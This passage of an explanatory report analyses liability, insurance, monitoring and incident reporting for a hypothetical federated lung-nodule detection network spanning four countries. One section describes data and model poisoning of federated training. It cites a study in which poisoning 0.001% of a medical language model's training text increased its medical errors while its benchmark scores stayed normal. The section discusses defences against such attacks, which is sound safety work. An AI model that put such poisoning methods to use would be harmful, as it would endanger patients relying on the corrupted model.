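Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Inside Privacy reported on 19 June that Hungary had adopted its law and that nine others had published bills: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Germany's bill reached the Bundestag on 25 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Modernisation of Product Liability Law was introduced to Federal Parliament* (2026).

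If a state missed the deadline, a patient there could not rely directly on the new presumptions against the software company, because a directive does not itself impose duties on private companies. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the patient might have a claim against the state.

Denmark's bill would let courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information. Under Finland's bill, courts could only order a company to present existing evidence in a particular form, and could not enforce those orders with fines. A Finnish claimant might therefore get the company's test results but not a new analysis of patients with scarred lungs.

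The new rules may change less in Finland than elsewhere. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Laasonen and Järvinen, 2026) notes that Finnish law already contains many of them. Finnish district courts decided fewer than five product liability compensation cases a year between 2021 and 2024, because companies' insurers paid most claims. Few judgments therefore show how a court would treat a defective diagnostic model.

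### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

Product liability usually does not reach the radiologist, the Finnish hospital or the Indian hospital, because they are not manufacturers. Anyone suing them must prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October.

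The proposal would have helped a patient who accused the Finnish hospital of using the model without proper oversight. It would have been less help with a claim against the Indian hospital, which was neither the provider nor the user of the product in Finland. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. If the model's failure cost the Finnish hospital money but injured nobody, the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the company or on other national law.

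### The records that could settle causation

The Centre needs to prove only that the finished model was defective, not why. But the company can pass the cost on to the Indian hospital only if it shows that the hospital's labels caused the defect.

The Finnish hospital's log should record the model version, the alert threshold, the exact scan, the model's score, and when the radiologist saw the result. This would show whether the model missed the nodule, the viewer failed to display an alert, or the radiologist dismissed one. The training records should show which members took part in each round and how many scans they used, and include a saved copy of each combined model. Each hospital also needs a list of its training scans, with every label, who wrote it and when.

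Even complete records may not prove that the labels caused the miss, so the members may have to retrain the model. Suppose the original gave the nodule a score of 0.31, below the alert threshold of 0.50. The institute trains the model five times with the original labels and five times with corrected ones, varying only the random settings within each set. If the scores were 0.27 to 0.36 with the original labels and 0.58 to 0.66 with the corrected ones, the labels would almost certainly be the cause. If the two ranges overlapped heavily, the test would provide little evidence either way.

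Federated training makes this evidence hard to get. The test needs all four hospitals, and some may have deleted scans or lost permission to use them. If the network used secure aggregation, the institute cannot later trace a bad update to one hospital. The Directive requires defendants to disclose only evidence at their disposal, and the company does not have the Indian labels. A Finnish court would normally have to request them through the Indian authorities.

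The AI Act will require companies and hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but people can bring product liability claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge. The network agreement should require members to keep the records needed to decide a claim for at least ten years after the last sale of each version. Hospitals can store the scans and labels locally in coded form, so the network does not need a central archive to preserve evidence.

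### Which court and whose law

In the EU, the Brussels I Regulation determines which country's courts can hear a claim, and the Rome II Regulation determines whose law governs harm outside a contract. Under Brussels I, the Centre could sue the company in Germany, where it is based, or in Finland, where the patient suffered the injury.

Brussels I largely leaves defendants from outside the EU to national rules, so Finnish law would decide whether a Finnish court could hear the claim against the Indian hospital. If the Centre won, it would have to bring a new case in India to enforce the Finnish judgment there, because Finland is not among the countries whose judgments Indian courts enforce directly.

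Rome II normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. Finnish law would therefore govern the claim over the labels, even though the mistake happened in India. Rome II has a separate rule for defective products, but Finnish courts use the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability instead. The Convention also leads to Finnish law here, because the patient lives in Finland and was injured there. The company therefore could not rely on Germany's more generous defence for undiscoverable defects.

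The members can choose a law and a forum for disputes among themselves. Arbitration is a good choice because Germany, Finland, the United States and India have all joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards. Arbitration would not bind a patient who never agreed to it.

### Remote specialists and telemedicine

Suppose the Finnish hospital had also sent the scan to a specialist in Munich, who missed the nodule too. Under the EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare, telemedicine takes place where the provider is established. German professional standards would therefore apply to the reading, even though the patient never left Finland.

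The Court of Justice interpreted this rule on 11 September 2025 in case C-115/24. An Austrian dentist examined patients in person, while a German company planned and monitored their treatment with transparent aligners. As Pinsent Masons explains, the court held that telemedicine covers only care that a provider in another member state delivers entirely through information and communication technology. It treated the remote and in-person parts separately, so German rules covered the company's remote work and Austrian rules covered the dentist's examinations.

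The case concerned professional rules, not compensation, and the 2011 directive does not affect Rome II. If the patient had no contract with the Munich specialist, a court could apply Finnish law to the claim while taking German professional standards into account. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a specialist who only advises the treating hospital. A company whose software returns an automatic finding is probably not a healthcare provider.

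Insurance may not cover everyone involved in a cross-border diagnosis. Pohjola's *Patient insurance* says that the company's policy covers telemedicine provided and received in Finland. Such a policy might not cover the Munich reading, although the patient could still claim for the Finnish radiologist's mistake. Before using a foreign specialist, the hospital should ask for written proof that the specialist's insurance covers patients in Finland.

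In the United States, doctors generally need a licence from the state where the patient is, with some exceptions for consultations between doctors. The Munich specialist could therefore need a state licence to regularly read scans for the American hospital. State law also governs malpractice, and some states cap damages for pain and suffering.

The US Supreme Court has held that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer over a device's safety, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. An American patient could therefore usually sue the manufacturer over a nodule detector cleared through 510(k).

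### How jurors judge radiologists who use AI

American malpractice cases may go before a jury, whose members could blame a radiologist for ignoring an AI system that was right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that 1,334 American adults took part. They read about a radiologist being sued by a patient or family over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer, then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Bernstein's team randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

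| What participants learned | Found against the radiologist: brain bleed | Found against the radiologist: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In a fifth group, the AI found the abnormality, but participants also learned that half its positive results were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that learning the error rates made participants more sympathetic to radiologists. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is perfect.

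The direction of the effect is convincing because it appeared in both cases. The percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts because the participants read a short description and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate. If the nodule had been missed at the American hospital, the fact that the model also missed it would probably not have protected the radiologist unless the jury learned how rarely the model misses nodules. The patient's lawyer could then respond that the model's error rate is much higher for scarred lungs.

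How radiologists use AI may also affect whether they are blamed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI flagged. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. The AI alert was correct in both scenarios, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases in which the model also misses the abnormality.

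German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 American adults with 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended a standard dose, German doctors rated accepting it as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31 on a seven-point scale), as did American adults (5.45 against 4.74). When it recommended a non-standard dose, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in all three groups.

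The American results matched those of an experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). These studies concerned choosing a dose rather than reading a scan, so they are only indirect evidence for radiology. But together with Bernstein's experiment, they suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to follow AI. At a hospital where only 8% of alerts are correct, radiologists who followed the AI out of fear of liability would send many healthy patients for unnecessary tests.

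### Compensation for data protection breaches

A network also risks claims from patients whose data it leaks, although the missed nodule does not in itself breach the GDPR. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles these patients to compensation for financial and other harm. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must show harm beyond the breach itself, but that the harm need not be serious. Each joint controller that shares responsibility for the harm may have to pay the full amount, and can then recover the others' shares from them.

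In a 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over data alone. If a leak exposed all 4,000 German training patients and each received that amount, the total would be €400,000, more than the loss from the missed nodule. The network therefore needs insurance for data claims as well as for medical injuries.

### Dividing the cost

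The members could divide the cost of the missed nodule in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who would bear the €300,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability: the network answers for injuries as if it were one organisation | The four hospitals, at €75,000 each if they share equally | Careful hospitals pay for others' mistakes |
| Network insurance | The insurer, apart from any agreed excess | Insurers have little experience of such risks |
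| National no-fault fund | Finnish patient insurance, unless it recovers the money | It covers only one country |
| Indemnity: one member promises to repay another's losses | The Indian hospital, if it promised to cover losses from its labels | It may be unable to pay |

Enterprise liability would be simplest for patients, who would not need to identify the member at fault. No general rule in the four countries treats such a network as one enterprise, so the members would have to create this liability by contract. Some hospitals would probably refuse to join if they had to pay for injuries to patients they had never treated.

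Insurance is a more acceptable way to spread the cost, but it may be expensive. If the network faced an average of one €300,000 claim every five years, claims would cost €60,000 a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That is more than half of a €100,000 annual licence fee. Laasonen and Järvinen expect product liability premiums in Finland to rise more than average for software companies, because their risks are hard to assess.

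No-fault funds suit patients best, but their terms differ between countries. Denmark's scheme covers misdiagnosis and defective equipment (Patienterstatningen, *What does it take to get compensation?*). Norway's normally requires an error or omission in care (NPE, *What are the criteria to qualify for compensation for a patient injury?*). Sweden's law covers only injuries connected with healthcare in Sweden (translation from the insurer Löf). A fund for the whole network would need its own money and a single definition of an avoidable injury.

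A shared model can also injure many patients in the same way. Finland's insurers jointly cover the part of a loss above €20 million if the injuries have the same origin. A €300,000 loss to each of 67 patients would exceed that level. The network's insurance policy should therefore have a limit high enough to cover a series of related claims.

Indemnities are easy to write but can be unfair. The Indian hospital would need more than 17 years to repay this one loss from its €17,500 annual share of licence income. An unlimited indemnity would also give hospitals a reason to hide labelling mistakes. The indemnity could not restrict the patient's rights, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small company that supplies it with a software component.

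The best arrangement for the four hospitals probably combines three kinds of insurance. National patient insurance would pay first where it exists, the company would insure its product, and a network policy would cover the hospitals and the institute. A hospital that broke the labelling protocol might pay the first €10,000 and face unlimited liability only for deliberate misconduct. It would lose this protection if it destroyed relevant records or refused to take part in retraining tests.

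## Running the network: monitoring, incidents and departures

A model that passed its tests in January can perform badly by June, because hospitals replace scanners and start seeing different patients. In the hypothetical nodule network, each hospital measures how well the model performs on its own patients, and the software company, as manufacturer, collects the figures. The research institute checks the updates whenever the network retrains the model.

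### Why a network average hides a failing hospital

Suppose the model finds 92% of nodules at the German, Finnish and American hospitals but only 60% at the Indian one. If every hospital has the same number of nodules, the network's sensitivity is:

(92 + 92 + 92 + 60) / 4 = 84%

This figure suggests a slightly weak model everywhere. Unequal case numbers can hide the problem even better.

| Hospital | Confirmed nodules | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
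|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| Finland | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| United States | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| India | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Network | 1,000 | 888 | 88.8% |

This model would meet a rule requiring 88% on average, although it misses 40 of the Indian hospital's nodules instead of the expected 8. If the German hospital had the problem instead, the average would fall to 79.2% and somebody would probably investigate. The company should therefore set a minimum for each hospital and check groups such as patients with scarred lungs.

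Small hospitals need a rule for investigating missed nodules that allows for chance. A hospital that confirms 20 nodules a quarter can expect one or two misses at 92% sensitivity. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more misses, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of quarters. If sensitivity dropped to 60%, the rule would trigger an investigation in about 95% of quarters, but a drop to 85% would trigger one in only about 17%, so the hospital should also check yearly totals to detect smaller drops.

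The model's misses are hard to count because nobody knows about them at first. To find them, radiologists can re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's findings. If they have come to rely on the model and overlook the same nodules, its measured sensitivity will be too high.

Other warning signs appear sooner. Each hospital can track the share of scans that trigger an alert, how often radiologists reject alerts, the slice thickness, the scanner's software version and the patients' ages. If the Finnish hospital's alert rate fell from 12% to 7% in the week after a scanner update, the update would be the likely cause. But if a new screening programme had started sending the hospital healthier people that week, a lower rate would be correct.

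The MDR already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act will also require a monitoring plan. Amendments by the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The company can only monitor what hospitals report to it, so its contracts should require them to provide monthly counts and advance notice of scanner changes.

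### How one member can damage the shared model

When the network retrains the model, one hospital's faulty update can harm patients at all the others. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection authority, describes two forms of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false data to a hospital's training set. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update, either at the hospital or in transit. Mistakes such as careless labelling or a wrong unit can do similar damage.

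In the earlier averaging example, the four hospitals' values for one parameter were 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and the weighted mean was 0.55. If the Indian hospital sent 9.0 instead of 0.90, the mean would rise to 1.36. Robust averaging uses a calculation less affected by extreme values, such as the median, which would stay at 0.55 here.

However, the median would be 0.55 for any Indian value above 0.60, including the genuine 0.90. The median protects the network from a corrupt Indian update because it doesn't reflect how much the Indian hospital differs from the others. If that difference comes from patients with scarred lungs, robust averaging could itself cause the poor results in India.

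To screen updates, the institute can compare each one with the others and hold back outliers, or test whether including it improves the combined model. The *TechDispatch* calls defences that test members' models and remove harmful ones "active", and considers them the most promising at present. But screening has a similar weakness. If the institute's test scans included few scarred lungs, it might reject an update that helps those patients. It should call the hospital before excluding an outlier.

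Accuracy tests can also miss an attack. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well on standard medical benchmarks as a model trained on unaltered text. The study used text models trained in one place, so the 0.001% figure does not carry over to nodule detection. But a network should not take a good overall score as proof that nobody has tampered with its model.

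Signed identities stop outsiders from posing as members, but they don't prevent a member from sending a corrupt update. In a review of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare, Zhang and colleagues found that 87 had no way to authenticate the participating computers. Their system, FLA³, adds authentication, and in a simulation with 54,446 blood samples its accuracy was comparable to that of centralised training.

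Secure aggregation makes screening harder, because the institute might see that the sum of the updates looks odd without knowing which hospital caused it. The institute can limit the size of each update and require a cryptographic proof that the hospital kept to the limit, though an attacker could still spread the damage over many rounds. For the four hospitals, the best compromise is probably to keep secure aggregation, limit update sizes and have every hospital test the combined model on its own scans. The institute should also save earlier versions of the model so that it can restore one if needed.

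### Who must report what, and when

A single event may have to be reported under several laws. The table gives the main deadlines for the invented network. They normally run from when the reporting body learns of the event.

| Event and law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Pending EU change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach: GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | **Digital Omnibus:** 96 hours, and only if the risk is high |
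| Significant cybersecurity incident: NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Hospital or company to national cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | **Digital Omnibus:** new national entry point |
| Serious device incident: MDR, Article 87 | Manufacturer to device authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Separate device reform: 30 days for some incidents |
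| Serious AI incident: AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to the national authority chosen for this | 15 days; 2 for a widespread infringement | None in the Digital Omnibus |
| US health data breach: HIPAA | Hospital to patients and health department | 60 days; for fewer than 500 patients, the department's deadline is 60 days after the end of the year | – |
| US device incident: FDA rules | Manufacturer to FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | – |
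| Indian cybersecurity incident | Hospital or company to CERT-In, the national response team | 6 hours | – |
| Indian data breach, from May 2027 | Hospital to Data Protection Board and patients | Without delay; details to the Board within 72 hours | – |
| Indian device incident | Import licence holder to CDSCO | 15 days for an unexpected serious event | – |

Under the GDPR, a hospital must also tell the affected patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The FDA expects manufacturers to report device events that happen abroad if they also sell the device in the United States. Finnish law separately requires hospitals to report device incidents to Fimea, the medicines agency.

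The AI Act adds little to incident reporting for medical devices. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, their manufacturers have to report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. A manufacturer may first submit an incomplete report, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

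The reporting duty and the other high-risk rules for devices start on 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Hospitals will have to inform the provider "immediately". Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours.

The changes marked "Digital Omnibus" come from the Council's negotiating position, as described by Cornelißen, and are not yet law. The Commission had proposed a single EU portal, run by the cybersecurity agency ENISA, for reports under five laws, according to slides from the Council of the EU. The Council instead wants one entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Finnish hospital could then report a breach and a cyberattack through the same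 channel, but an attack that also hit the German hospital would still require reports in both countries.

The proposed device reform would extend the 15-day reporting deadline to 30 days, except for public health threats, deaths and serious deterioration in health, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. It would also make reporting cybersecurity incidents involving devices compulsory, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. Thirty days is a long time for a shared model, since the same fault could affect every hospital that uses it. The network agreement should require members to warn each other within 24 hours, whatever the legal deadline.

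### When a patient or hospital leaves

If a patient withdraws consent, earlier training on their scan remains lawful under the GDPR. The hospital must exclude the scan from future training rounds. It must also erase the training copy unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The original normally stays in the patient's medical record.

The GDPR does not specifically address models that have already been trained on the scan. If tests show that the shared model is anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. Otherwise the patient can in principle demand erasure from the model too. Researchers may refuse if erasure would make their research impossible or seriously impair it, but it is unsettled whether the cost of retraining for one patient meets that standard. The Council's Digital Omnibus draft of 21 May 2026 would have excused developers from re-engineering a model to erase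 health data, but only if they had collected the data by accident. If the training itself was unlawful, an authority may order the deletion of the whole model, according to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

In the United States, a patient who revokes a HIPAA authorisation cannot undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. When a patient withdraws consent in India, the new Act will require hospitals to stop using the data and normally erase them, but the withdrawal will not make earlier use unlawful. Jacquemin warns that it may be harder to determine who answers patients' requests in a network with many intermediaries. The patient's own hospital should take every request and pass it on.

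A hospital's departure does not by itself require the others to retrain the model. Whether they must depends on the exit clause in their agreement. But if the hospital leaves because its ethics approval or legal ground was invalid, the members must examine whether they can keep the model at all. A hospital that continues to use the model after leaving still needs safety warnings from the company.

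Subtracting the departing hospital's last contribution does not remove all of its influence. Without the Indian hospital's update, the example parameter would be 0.51 instead of 0.55, but the other three hospitals began that round from a model that the Indian hospital had already influenced. With secure aggregation, the institute would not have the Indian hospital's individual update to subtract.

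Retraining the model without the withdrawn records is the most reliable way to remove their influence. The institute can start from scratch or from a version saved before the hospital joined. The remaining hospitals must still have their scans and permission to use them, and the company may need approval for the new version.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than full retraining because it adjusts the existing model, for instance by training it to fit the withdrawn scans less well and then restoring its accuracy on the remaining ones. The institute can test the result with a membership inference attack, which tries to identify the scans used in training. If the attack flags withdrawn scans no more often than scans not used in training, that is useful evidence that the unlearning worked, but a better attack might still succeed. Comparison with a fully retrained model is a stronger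 test, but it requires the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

Even that comparison may show little for one patient among 10,000, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one patient's scan. Differential privacy is more useful here because it limits each patient's influence from the start, but its guarantee is much weaker when a hospital withdraws 1,000 patients at once. The network could therefore leave individual patients out of the next scheduled version and reserve full retraining for hospitals whose data were unlawful or badly labelled.

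### An attack on the example network

Suppose that in October 2029 an intruder breaks into the Finnish hospital's training computer, and that today's deadlines still apply. Hour 0 is when the hospital confirms the attack.

| Hour | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finnish hospital's security team | It finds that the intruder copied 2,000 patients' coded scans and the key to the codes, and altered the training program. It isolates the computer and saves the logs. |
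| 1 | Finnish hospital and institute | The hospital calls the institute, which revokes the hospital's certificate, stops training and warns the company and the other members. |
| 3 | Institute | It traces the altered program back six weeks. Version 4 of the model, which the company released ten days ago, includes the corrupt updates. |
| 4 | Company | It tells all hospitals to return to version 3 and keeps an unchanged copy of version 4 for investigators. In an urgent case, the MDR lets it act before it reports the correction. |
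| 6 | Indian hospital | It reports the tampered model to CERT-In, whose list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. |
| 20 | Finnish hospital | It sends the 24-hour warning to the national cybersecurity authority. |
| 30 | German hospital | Its radiologists re-read ten days of scans, find three missed nodules, recall the patients and inform the company. |
| 48 | Company | It concludes that the misses could have led to serious harm and prepares its report to BfArM, due within 15 days of hour 30. It also checks whether the FDA's five-day deadline applies. |
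| 70 | Finnish hospital | It notifies the data protection authority, sends the full cybersecurity notification and writes to the 2,000 patients. |

India has the shortest deadline, although the break-in was in Finland and the intruder took no Indian records. The American hospital has no breach to report under HIPAA, because only Finnish data was taken. If version 4 missed more nodules in a group protected by discrimination law, the company would also have to consider reporting this under the AI Act.

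Secure aggregation had hidden the Finnish hospital's unusual updates from the institute. The institute now restarts training with the other three hospitals, using a model saved seven weeks earlier. The Finnish hospital can rejoin after an outside specialist has checked its computer and the institute has issued it a new certificate.
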